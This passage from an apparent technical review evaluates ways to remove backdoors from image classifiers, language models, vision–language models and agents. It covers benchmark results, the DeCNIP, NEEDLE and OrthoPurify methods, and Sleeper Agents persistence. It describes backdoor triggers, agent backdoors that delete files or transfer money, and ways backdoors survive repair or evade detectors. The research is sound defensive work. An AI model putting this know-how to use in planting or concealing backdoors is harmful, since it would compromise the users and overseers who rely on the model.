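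The imbalance can be larger between convolutional networks and transformers. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that on CIFAR-100, before any defence, the Blended attack had an average ASR of 99.46% on the transformer ViT-B/16 but only 37% to 51% on three convolutional networks. The Narcissus attack was less successful on the transformer (47.19%) than on the convolutional networks (61% to 84%). These differences are much smaller in the average over attacks, which is roughly 77% for the transformer and 66% to 76% for the convolutional networks.

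Weak backdoors also lower the scores that defences can get. Karayalçin and colleagues note that some of BackdoorBench's ViT-B/16 models reach an ASR of only about 40% to 70% when the attacker poisons 1% of the data. If a repair lowers the ASR from 50% to 10% without any loss of accuracy, BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating is (0.40 + 1)/2 = 0.70. If it lowers the ASR from 100% to 10%, the rating is 0.95. The defence gets a lower rating on the first model, although the final ASR is the same on both.

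### NAD on four architectures

Abad and colleagues' systematisation of knowledge (SoK) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences, published between 2018 and 2025, and reports more than 3,000 new experiments. Most of the papers used one to three types of model, most commonly ResNets. More than 73% of the defences had results on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST, but only about 20% had results on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues therefore worried that researchers had fitted defences too closely to ResNets and small images.

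The paper's own experiments used ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, with MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They covered 16 defences, including some that only detect backdoors, each run with the default settings from its published code. Fine-Pruning and ANP were not among them. BAN, which uses weight perturbation, was used as a detector, and I-BAU perturbs images rather than weights. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about distillation, through NAD, than about pruning or adversarial weight perturbation.

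On CIFAR-100, NAD gave the best combination of accuracy and ASR on the convolutional networks. Accuracy was between the mid-60s and the mid-70s, and the ASR averaged about 25% but varied widely by attack. NAD reduced the ASR to 1% or less against triggers that simply add a patch or pattern, but Narcissus was much harder to remove.

The results below average over all four architectures, in per cent:

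| Share of training data poisoned | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | 68.3 | 65.1 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ASR | 0.6 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet-1K, ASR | 50.0 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

NAD appears to have greatly reduced the vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100. Accuracy over all four networks averages about 64%. If the convolutional networks averaged at least 65% and each network counts equally, ViT-B/16 scored no higher than the low 60s. It scored 91% without an attack or a defence, so it would have lost nearly 30 points, compared with at most about 11 for the convolutional networks. This is only an estimate, since some runs failed and the averages may not weight the networks equally.

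On ImageNet-1K, NAD reduced every kind of network to 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The ASRs suggest that each network assigned every image to a single class. This gives an ASR of 100% if that class is the attack's target and 0% otherwise. An average of 42.9% is consistent with an ASR of 100% in three of seven runs and 0% in the other four.

Training with NAD probably broke down, perhaps because a setting chosen for small images was far too strong. A backdoor that resists removal cannot be the cause, since NAD also ruined the models that had no backdoor. A defender would notice the low clean accuracy at once and lower the setting, so the result is a warning about NAD's defaults more than about distillation on large images.

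### Damage to models without a backdoor

A defender who repairs every untrusted model will mostly repair clean ones. When Abad and colleagues checked whether papers had considered this case, they found that most did not discuss it. Their own tests give these average accuracies on models without a backdoor, in per cent:

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 69.4 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 0.1 |
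| I-BAU | 39.6 | 1.2 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | 14.7 |
| MetaSift | 12.6 | 70.9 |

NAD lowered the CIFAR-100 models' accuracy by about 12 points and I-BAU by about 40, without any benefit. Drops this large would make it hard to justify repairing models as a precaution. But a defender can measure the drop on the clean set and keep the original model if it is too large, so the main harm is wasted time.

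The ImageNet-1K baseline is less certain than the CIFAR-100 baseline. ResNet-18 scored 57.72% on ImageNet-1K without an attack, but about 64% to 65% with one. Backdoors do not normally improve a model, so the clean network probably trained badly in that run, which would also explain how MetaSift scored above the baseline.

MetaSift searches the training data for a clean subset before training begins, so it is not a repair method, but its results are useful here because they run against the usual expectation that a defence does worse on larger data. It left CIFAR-100 models nearly useless but worked well on ImageNet-1K, where the ASR was close to zero and accuracy was about 66% to 80% on all four architectures. The vision transformer did particularly well. Many other defences did worst on ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, and on MNIST many lowered its accuracy while the convolutional networks stayed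 accurate. Whether the transformer looks hard to defend therefore depends on both the defence and the dataset.

Abad and colleagues' clearest example of a defence that suits convolutional networks is Trap and Replace. On CIFAR-100 it cut the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. During training, it tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can then replace. The defender has to choose that part in advance, and a choice that works in a convolutional network may be wrong for a transformer. Pruning, distillation and weight perturbation start from a trained model and don't involve this choice, so the example shows little about them.

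### Repairing vision transformers

In a small trial of Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS) on vision transformers, Dunnett and colleagues masked embedding dimensions. This is a demanding test because every layer uses those dimensions. Poor results would be evidence against pruning embedding dimensions, but would not show what happens when other units are pruned.

A fair test of ANP on a transformer would mask MLP neurons instead of relying on BatchNorm. A benchmark whose ANP code expects BatchNorm has to leave ANP out, so its results don't show whether ANP works on transformers.

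Two studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether backdoors can be removed from vision transformers. Eggen and colleagues designed backdoors to be undetectable, and these often kept working after pruning. Ordinary backdoors may be easier to prune. Karayalçin and colleagues nearly eliminated ordinary backdoors on CIFAR-10 by removing a single direction from the weights of ViT-B/16.

A vision transformer's design therefore doesn't make its backdoors permanent, but Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to find the direction. It remains uncertain whether a defender with only clean images can find the right change, and tests of existing defences have hardly measured this.

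The BackdoorBench models that Karayalçin and colleagues used had poisoning ratios of 1%, 5% and 10%. The available attacks differed between datasets, which limits comparisons. According to the paper, WaNet, SSBA and the Trojan attack were available for all three datasets. BadNets, Blended and BPP were available for CIFAR-10, and the input-aware attack for CIFAR-100. An advantage of using public models is that the researchers could not, even by accident, train backdoors that suited their method.

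### Settings chosen for other networks

A defence can fail on a new architecture because its default settings came from another one. Wu and colleagues took the settings in BackdoorBench from the original papers where they could. Otherwise they searched for values that reproduced a paper's results on the same or a similar network, and kept those values for all the other networks. They argue that tuning each method for every situation would be unrealistic, because nobody knows a rule for choosing the values in practice.

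BackdoorBench's default settings for NAD use three matching weights (500, 1,000 and 1,000), which fit the three groups of blocks in NAD's original network but not the 12 equal layers of ViT-B/16. Even on PreAct-ResNet18, Wu and colleagues found that too large a weight severely reduced accuracy, while too small a weight did not remove the Blended backdoor.

Pruning thresholds are just as sensitive, and ANP's threshold did not carry over even between two groups' 18-layer residual networks. In BackdoorBench, Fine-Pruning can reduce clean accuracy by up to 10% of its original value, whereas Liu and colleagues stopped pruning after a loss of about four percentage points. When Wu and colleagues varied ANP's threshold, a higher value often removed BadNets and SIG backdoors more effectively but made little difference against the input-aware attack.

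Abad and colleagues accept that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they could be, but they consider it the only fair and realistic choice. They are right in the case of a defender who has to use a method as published, and for that defender the failures are real. But the failures are weak evidence against the underlying ideas, because a method may need only a different threshold to work on a new architecture. A defender could choose some settings, such as the strength of NAD's matching loss, by clean accuracy alone, and researchers could do the same without giving themselves an unfair advantage.

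### Datasets and pretraining

Researchers often change the dataset together with the architecture. In BackdoorBench, most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets of smaller or simpler images, even with the architecture fixed at PreAct-ResNet18 and 5% of the training data poisoned. If a paper tests a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on larger images, the dataset could therefore account for any difference in the results.

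Abad and colleagues measured how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets. For one experiment, their score is the average distance of the ASRs from their mean:

score = (1/number of datasets) · Σ |ASR on a dataset − mean ASR|

They then average the score over all experiments. If a defence leaves ASRs of 10%, 20% and 60% on three datasets, the mean is 30% and the score is (20 + 10 + 30)/3 = 20. Most defences varied considerably. A low score only shows that a defence is consistent. One that leaves an ASR of 90% everywhere would score a perfect 0. I-BAU had one of the lowest scores, although it reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to about 1% or 2%. Researchers could measure how well a defence carries over between architectures by applying the same formula to several of them on one dataset, as long as they also reported clean accuracy.

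The dataset can change the attack as well. On CIFAR-10, BackdoorBench's BadNets trigger is a white 3 × 3-pixel square in the bottom right corner. Wu and colleagues used a larger trigger on Tiny ImageNet, which they say is why the attack worked better there than on some other datasets. Resizing the images can also change the attack on a transformer. If a 32-pixel image is enlarged to the usual 224 pixels, the square becomes 21 × 21 pixels and covers parts of four patches, so the transformer receives the trigger in pieces, while a convolutional network can detect all of it with a few filters.

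Pretraining is harder to separate from architecture. People usually pretrain vision transformers on a large general dataset and then fine-tune them on the task, but often train small convolutional networks from scratch. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 reached 91% accuracy and the convolutional networks reached 72% to 79%, a gap that almost certainly reflects this difference in training. A backdoor added during fine-tuning enters a network that already has most of the features it needs. The backdoor might consist of a few small changes to the weights, which would make it easier to remove, or it might reuse existing features, which would make it harder to remove without damaging the network.

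The same problem can occur with a single architecture. Min and colleagues used ResNet-18 on three datasets, but for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet they started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-1K, because training from scratch would have given much lower accuracy. This was sensible for a realistic test, but it means that a difference between their CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet results could come from the images, the number of classes or the pretraining.

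Some differences between architectures may be due to chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets to attack a ResNet-18 with 0.5% of the CIFAR-100 data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half. BackdoorBench, using a different dataset, found less variation in most of its repeated runs, with Neural Cleanse and one other defence as the main exceptions. A single run per architecture is therefore reliable for only some methods.

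These tests show that some published code does not run on networks without BatchNorm, and that default settings often fail on new combinations of network and dataset. There is much less support for the stronger claim that pruning, distillation and weight perturbation work less well on transformers because of their architecture. NAD's apparent loss of accuracy on ViT-B/16 could be due to the architecture, but badly chosen settings would explain it equally well.

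### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

A researcher who wants to isolate the architecture would need to keep these things the same:

- **Data**: the dataset, the image resolution and the clean set.
- **Training history**: either all the networks are pretrained on the same images or none are.
- **Starting point**: similar clean accuracy and similar ASR before the repair. The poisoning ratio may have to differ between networks to achieve this, so the researcher should test several ratios on each.
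- **Trigger**: the same size relative to the image, with its position varied so that it does not always fall on the same patch boundary.
- **Tuning**: the same number of trial settings for each network, chosen without access to the trigger.
- **Units**: the nearest equivalents, such as channels in a convolutional network and MLP neurons in a transformer.

Each network also needs a clean counterpart that goes through the same repair, to separate damage done by the method itself from damage caused by removing the backdoor.

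Exact matching will not always be possible. A transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 may never reach a ResNet's accuracy, and a weak attack may not reach the same ASR on both at any poisoning ratio. Changing one component at a time avoids some of these difficulties. The comparison of VGG-19 with and without BatchNorm is a good example, and a researcher could do the same with a ResNet by replacing BatchNorm with LayerNorm, or ReLU with GELU, before testing attention. ConvNeXt is a useful intermediate case because it has LayerNorm and GELU but no attention heads. If ANP, applied to equivalent units, worked on ConvNeXt but failed on a vision transformer of similar size and training, attention would become a more plausible cause of the failure.

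Comparing architectures also takes many runs. If the ASR after a repair has a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, reliably detecting a 20-point difference between two architectures takes about 16 runs on each, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 64. Abad and colleagues' experiments already used more than 170 days of computing time, so a controlled study would probably have to test fewer defences and repeat each test more often.

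## Tests on language and vision–language models

A backdoored image classifier gives the wrong label, whereas a backdoored language model might insult the user, refuse a harmless request, insert an extra line into a program or, if it controls other software, transfer money. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic or a style of writing. Language models also have billions of weights, most of which their users never retrain. These differences disrupt particular steps of the repair methods designed for image classifiers.

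### Which steps stop working

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) has the most trouble with text output because it relies on perturbed networks drifting towards the target class. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and any wrong token raises the loss. If the backdoor's response is "You are stupid!", ANP's search could raise the loss by making "You" a likely first word, but it could also do so by garbling the grammar, which affects every token of the answer. ANP may then delete units that have nothing to do with the backdoor.

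Fine-Pruning stops removing neurons when accuracy on clean inputs falls below a set threshold. This rule doesn't carry over to a chatbot, because no single accuracy score covers all its abilities. A defender who monitors only scores on a multiple-choice exam may prune away the model's ability to write code without noticing.

Triggers made of ordinary language also undermine Fine-Pruning's ranking, which assumes that the backdoor's units are inactive on clean inputs. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted a backdoor in Llama 2 with the trigger "Current year: 2024". The full phrase made the model comply with 66% of harmful requests, and "2024" alone with 54%. A unit that responds to "2024" will also be active on plenty of clean text. But part of the 54% may come from fine-tuning on harmful examples, which can weaken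 a model's refusals even without a trigger.

Adapters blur what a unit is. Instead of retraining a whole model, many users add a small set of new weights, an adapter, and train only that. The common LoRA adapter changes a pretrained matrix W₀ to

W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are thin matrices. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, W₀ has about 16.8 million weights and the adapter has 65,536. An attacker who trains only the adapter changes only BA, but deleting a unit of W also removes that unit's pretrained weights. Fine-Pruning and ANP would then destroy trusted weights along with suspect ones.

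Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) would probably have difficulty with its first step, fine-tuning the backdoored model on clean data to make a teacher. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) fine-tuned two backdoored language models on 100 clean examples, and the average ASR over six attacks was still 69% in one model and 65% in the other. They did not test NAD, but these results suggest that its teacher would often still respond to the trigger. NAD would also have to keep two copies of the model in memory, each taking about 16 GB for a model with 8 billion two-byte weights.

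### Pruning attention heads

In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) compared six ways of choosing attention heads to delete. Despite the title, they tested BERT, an older and much smaller transformer, on classifying sentences as positive or negative. The attacker wanted negative sentences classified as positive, so the attack still had a target class. One trigger was a sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause, and the other was a biblical or poetic style.

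The gradient-based strategy scores each head by how strongly the clean loss depends on the weights that produce its K:

score = Σ over batches ‖∂Loss/∂W_K‖₂

The method deletes the lowest-scoring heads in steps until validation accuracy falls below 85%, restores the most important heads deleted in the last step, and fine-tunes the pruned model. The reinforcement-learning strategy usually deletes the head with the lowest importance score but sometimes picks one at random. Bayesian pruning deletes the heads whose outputs vary least when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

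The table gives clean accuracy, then the share of triggered negative sentences that the model classified as positive, in per cent:

| Method | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 91.94 / 41.73 | 92.26 / 35.37 |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 91.53 / 33.35 | 91.29 / 28.22 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 91.61 / 31.71 | 91.32 / 30.29 |
| Reinforcement-learning pruning | 92.70 / 35.54 | 92.83 / 28.11 |
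| Bayesian pruning | 92.61 / 37.37 | 92.59 / 29.52 |

The best strategy for each trigger beat plain fine-tuning by 7 to 10 points, but raising the learning rate did almost as well, with differences of 1.6 and 0.1 points that are well within the run-to-run variation. It is unclear how much of the remaining 28% to 32% comes from the backdoor, since rewriting a sentence in biblical style could mislead a clean classifier too. The defender also had 60,570 clean sentences to train on, far more than the clean sets in most image tests.

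Head pruning did not do much better on models that generate text. Li, Han and colleagues tested a gradient-based method and PURE, an earlier head-pruning defence, on five such models. The average attack success rate fell from 65% to 31% with the gradient-based method and to 32% with PURE. The gradient-based method also noticeably damaged general performance, as removing half the heads did in *ToxScreen*.

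### Critical neuron isolation pruning

Li, Han and colleagues propose a method of their own, DeCNIP, for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It works in four steps:

1. Search for a three-token string that makes the model treat harmful requests as it treats harmless ones.
2. Record each MLP neuron's average activation a on ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless, and its average a′ on harmful requests with the string.
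3. Flag the neurons whose activation changes a lot.
4. Multiply the flagged neurons' weights by a small factor.

The method flags a neuron in step 3 if both averages are positive and

a′ − a > η and (a′ − a)/a > λ

In two of the three weight matrices of a gated MLP, the method also flags neurons whose average changes sign and shifts by more than η. For Llama 2, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron that rises from 2.0 to 3.2 meets both conditions, because it changes by 1.2, or 60%. One that rises from 6.0 to 7.2 also changes by 1.2, but that is a relative change of 20%, which is below λ. For Llama 3.1, η is 1.5, so the method would flag neither. Li, Han and colleagues chose η and λ for each model to keep the number of altered neurons reasonable, and the method altered about 0.1% of neurons on average.

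The DeCNIP experiments covered four attacks on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from three families (Llama, Gemma and Qwen). DeCNIP lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 65.18% to 2.90% on the strings it had found and to 2.52% on the original triggers. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. On a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, the ASR fell from 56.53% to 7.33%.

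The strings were mostly gibberish and looked little like the real triggers, but they worked about as well. The search adapts a technique that can also make models without a backdoor comply with harmful requests, so finding such a string does not prove that a model has a backdoor.

DeCNIP is meant for defenders who don't know the trigger, but in the experiments it accepted a string only if its ASR reached 90% of the original trigger's, which such a defender wouldn't know. A defender would have to choose the threshold some other way, and a poor choice could leave the method with no string or a weak one. The size of the factor in step 4 is also unclear, because the paper's table of settings gives 0.01, but its text recommends 0.1 and says that very low values badly damage the model.

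### Weight orthogonalisation

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, requires the defender to already know the trigger. Like Karayalçin and colleagues' work on vision transformers, it treats the backdoor as one direction in each layer. Simply removing this direction from a Gemma 3 model lowered the ASR of an insult backdoor from 100% to 5.5%. But the model's rate of harmful responses to harmful prompts then rose by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse.

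NEEDLE therefore removes the backdoor direction b while protecting four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix R. For a matrix W that writes to the embedding dimensions, the edit is

u = b − R Rᵀ b

W_new = W − u (bᵀ W) / ‖u‖²

In a two-dimensional example, the only refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8), and one column of W is (2, 1). The column's backdoor component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting that component along b leaves (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor but cuts the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE instead subtracts along u = (0, 0.8) and gets (2, −1.5), which also removes the backdoor component but keeps the refusal component at 2. This requires a larger change to the weights, which grows as the backdoor direction gets closer to the refusal directions.

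Editing one layer changes the input to later layers, so NEEDLE works through layers 12 to 34 in order and makes a small correction after each edit to keep the refusal components near their original values.

Averaged over six attacks, NEEDLE lowered the ASR from 99.50% to 1.67% on Gemma 3 and from 99.08% to 5.00% on Qwen3, both with 4 billion parameters. Clean performance fell by less than 1% on average. The fairest comparison is with fine-tuning on prompts that contain the known trigger and have normal answers, because it uses the same knowledge as NEEDLE. Fine-tuning left an average ASR of about 30% on both models. It failed on backdoors that insert a line of code, leaving an ASR of 84% to 92%, while NEEDLE removed them completely. But fine-tuning did better on Qwen3 when the backdoor's response was a refusal, leaving 0.5%, compared with 11.5% and 15.5% for NEEDLE. The direction to remove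 and the directions to protect overlap most in this case.

NEEDLE also removed most of an insult backdoor from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and from models in which the attacker had trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether the models relearn their backdoors.

The main settings were the same for both families, but the correction after each edit needed a different formula because Qwen3 adds the MLP's output directly to the token's representation, whereas Gemma 3 normalises it first. When Kim and colleagues estimated b from only the last token of the prompt and removed the direction without protecting refusal, the ASR stayed at 100% on Gemma 3 but fell to 9% on Qwen3. Averaging over all the generated tokens worked on both models.

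### Hijacked directions in vision–language models

A vision–language model usually consists of an image encoder, a language model and an adapter that converts image features into a form the language model can use. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* looks mainly at backdoors that an attacker plants by training the adapter. The method, OrthoPurify, does not require the trigger. It needs 64 clean examples and the public weights that the adapter had before the suspect training:

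1. Subtract the public weights from the suspect ones to get the suspect update, ΔW.
2. Train the public adapter for eight steps on the clean examples, and calculate its update in the same way.
3. In each weight matrix, find the ten strongest directions of each update.
4. Remove from the suspect update any direction that lies at more than 50° to the clean update's directions.

If the columns of D are the directions to remove, the repaired weights are

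W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW · D Dᵀ

Suppose the clean update's directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the suspect update's are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.26, 0.97). The first suspect direction matches a clean one exactly. The second is at about 75° to the plane spanned by the clean directions, so the method removes it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first of two models tested, most directions of the backdoored updates were within 30° of those of a clean update, but one was more than 70° away.

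For comparison, the experimenters applied Fine-Pruning and ANP to the adapter only. Fine-Pruning used 1,000 clean examples. ANP used 500 for LLaVA but only 128 for the other model, Qwen3-VL-8B, because of the computation ANP needed. The table gives the ASR in per cent, first for captioning images and then for answering questions about them. TrojVLM and VLOOD are attacks designed for vision–language models.

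| Attack | LLaVA, Fine-Pruning | LLaVA, ANP | Qwen3-VL, Fine-Pruning | Qwen3-VL, ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.59 / 4.49 | 74.20 / 83.01 | 96.88 / 94.34 | 99.80 / 100.00 |
| Blended | 86.91 / 97.85 | 86.00 / 90.43 | 55.08 / 62.50 | 95.70 / 96.88 |
| WaNet | 52.34 / 21.68 | 81.60 / 4.10 | 1.17 / 54.88 | 99.80 / 94.92 |
| SSBA | 16.99 / 89.45 | 8.80 / 0.20 | 16.02 / 0.00 | 99.41 / 99.80 |
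| TrojVLM | 3.71 / 69.92 | 44.80 / 42.38 | 70.31 / 99.80 | 100.00 / 100.00 |
| VLOOD | 0.78 / 0.00 | 25.20 / 99.02 | 22.66 / 0.00 | 99.80 / 100.00 |

OrthoPurify lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all 24 tests with the same settings. Fine-Pruning got the ASR below 10% in eight tests, and ANP did so in three. Even when ANP succeeded, it sometimes ruined the model. Against SSBA, it lowered the ASR to 0.20%, but the model's score on clean questions fell from 66.41 to 17.97. Against VLOOD, that score fell to 0.13 and the backdoor still worked on 99.02% of triggered images.

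ANP's failure on Qwen3-VL is weak evidence against the idea behind it, because the smaller sample and the settings may both have hurt its performance. The perturbation budget was 0.012, compared with 0.4 in Wu and Wang's tests on image classifiers, and changes that small may not activate the backdoor.

OrthoPurify's success seems to depend on which directions it removes, not just on damage to the adapter. Removing the same number of directions at random left an average ASR of 37% to 71%, depending on the attack. Keeping only the suspicious directions of the update did not restore the backdoor's strength. The backdoor therefore needs these directions, but they are not enough on their own.

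An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect update to stay closer to the clean one. The attack success rate then stayed above 91% at the 50° threshold and fell to 0% only when the threshold was lowered to 20°. A defender could use 20° from the start, since clean performance stayed about the same in this test. Repairing a model that has no backdoor can reduce its performance. It lowered a clean LLaVA model's question-answering score from 71.03 to 66.93, although the scores in three similar tests rose.

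### Persistence after further training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of whether language-model backdoors survive further training. Some did survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Adversarial training may even have made the models better at recognising their triggers. Li, Han and colleagues say the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Later studies, including one by Kim and colleagues, often reuse the trigger "Current year: 2024", but removing a backdoor with that trigger from a small model does not show that the same repair would have worked on the original models.

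Huang and colleagues studied backdoors in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using other software. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it, for example, delete files or transfer money when it encountered a certain place name, network address, language or formal style. They then tested a defence for cases where the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and trains the model to ignore its trigger, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor.

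In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's response. Training away the second backdoor removed most of what was left, and the original's ASR ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. That figure overstates the effect of this second step, because planting the second backdoor had already erased some of those originals. Models with two to four original backdoors were harder to repair, and planting another backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals.

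Huang and colleagues also examined one repaired model with a technique that estimates which words each layer's activations make more likely. Words related to the original trigger still appeared in the middle layers, although the model behaved normally. The researchers interpret this as a remaining awareness of the trigger. However, before the repair, the same kind of words had also appeared when the model was given a harmless network address. The words may therefore be a response to network addresses in general, and a relearning test would give better evidence of whether any of the backdoor remained.

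A repair like this can also improve a model's detection score without removing the backdoor. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied two retrievers, networks that choose which documents a search agent reads. Before any repair, the trigger lowered the agents' answer scores by 19 to 31 points, while scores without the trigger were within two points of those with a clean retriever. They found that planting and removing a second backdoor with limited training can weaken the signs that detectors look for while the original backdoor keeps working.

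### What the newer methods depend on

| Method | Model families tested | Settings changed between models | Needs a clean reference model | Needs the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pruning | 1 (BERT) | Only one model tested | No | No |
| DeCNIP | 3 (Llama, Gemma, Qwen) | Yes, both activation thresholds | No | No, but the tests used the real trigger's ASR |
| NEEDLE | 2 (Gemma, Qwen) | No, apart from the different correction for Gemma | No | Yes |
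| OrthoPurify | 2 (LLaVA, Qwen3-VL) | No | No, but it needs the weights from before the suspect training | No |
| Planting and removing a second backdoor | 1 (Qwen3) | Only one model tested | No | No |

DeCNIP, NEEDLE and OrthoPurify don't need BatchNorm, ReLU units or an image grid, so they avoid several obstacles that older methods face on transformers. DeCNIP and NEEDLE still depend on architecture, but mostly through other components. DeCNIP is built around gated MLPs, and its thresholds must suit the size of each model's activations. NEEDLE depends on where the model normalises its values.

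The tests were also less varied than the number of model families suggests. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models are all transformers with gated MLPs, yet the same repair can succeed on one and fail on another. In Li, Han and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on safety examples cut the ASR to between 1% and 3% on Gemma 2 and two Qwen models but left it at 53% and 54% on two Llama models. In Kim and colleagues' tests, CROW, which fine-tunes a model so that neighbouring layers behave more alike, left an average ASR of 5% on Gemma 3 and 63% on Qwen3. Because these architectures are so similar, differences in how the models were trained may be just as important as differences in architecture.

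OrthoPurify has the best claim to work regardless of architecture. The two adapters in its main tests have quite different designs, and the same settings removed a BadNets backdoor from an image classifier based on a vision transformer, cutting the ASR from 95.29% to 0%. However, the defender needs the model's earlier weights to calculate the suspect update. If the backdoor was already in those weights, subtracting them cancels it out of the update, so the method misses it and it stays in the repaired model.
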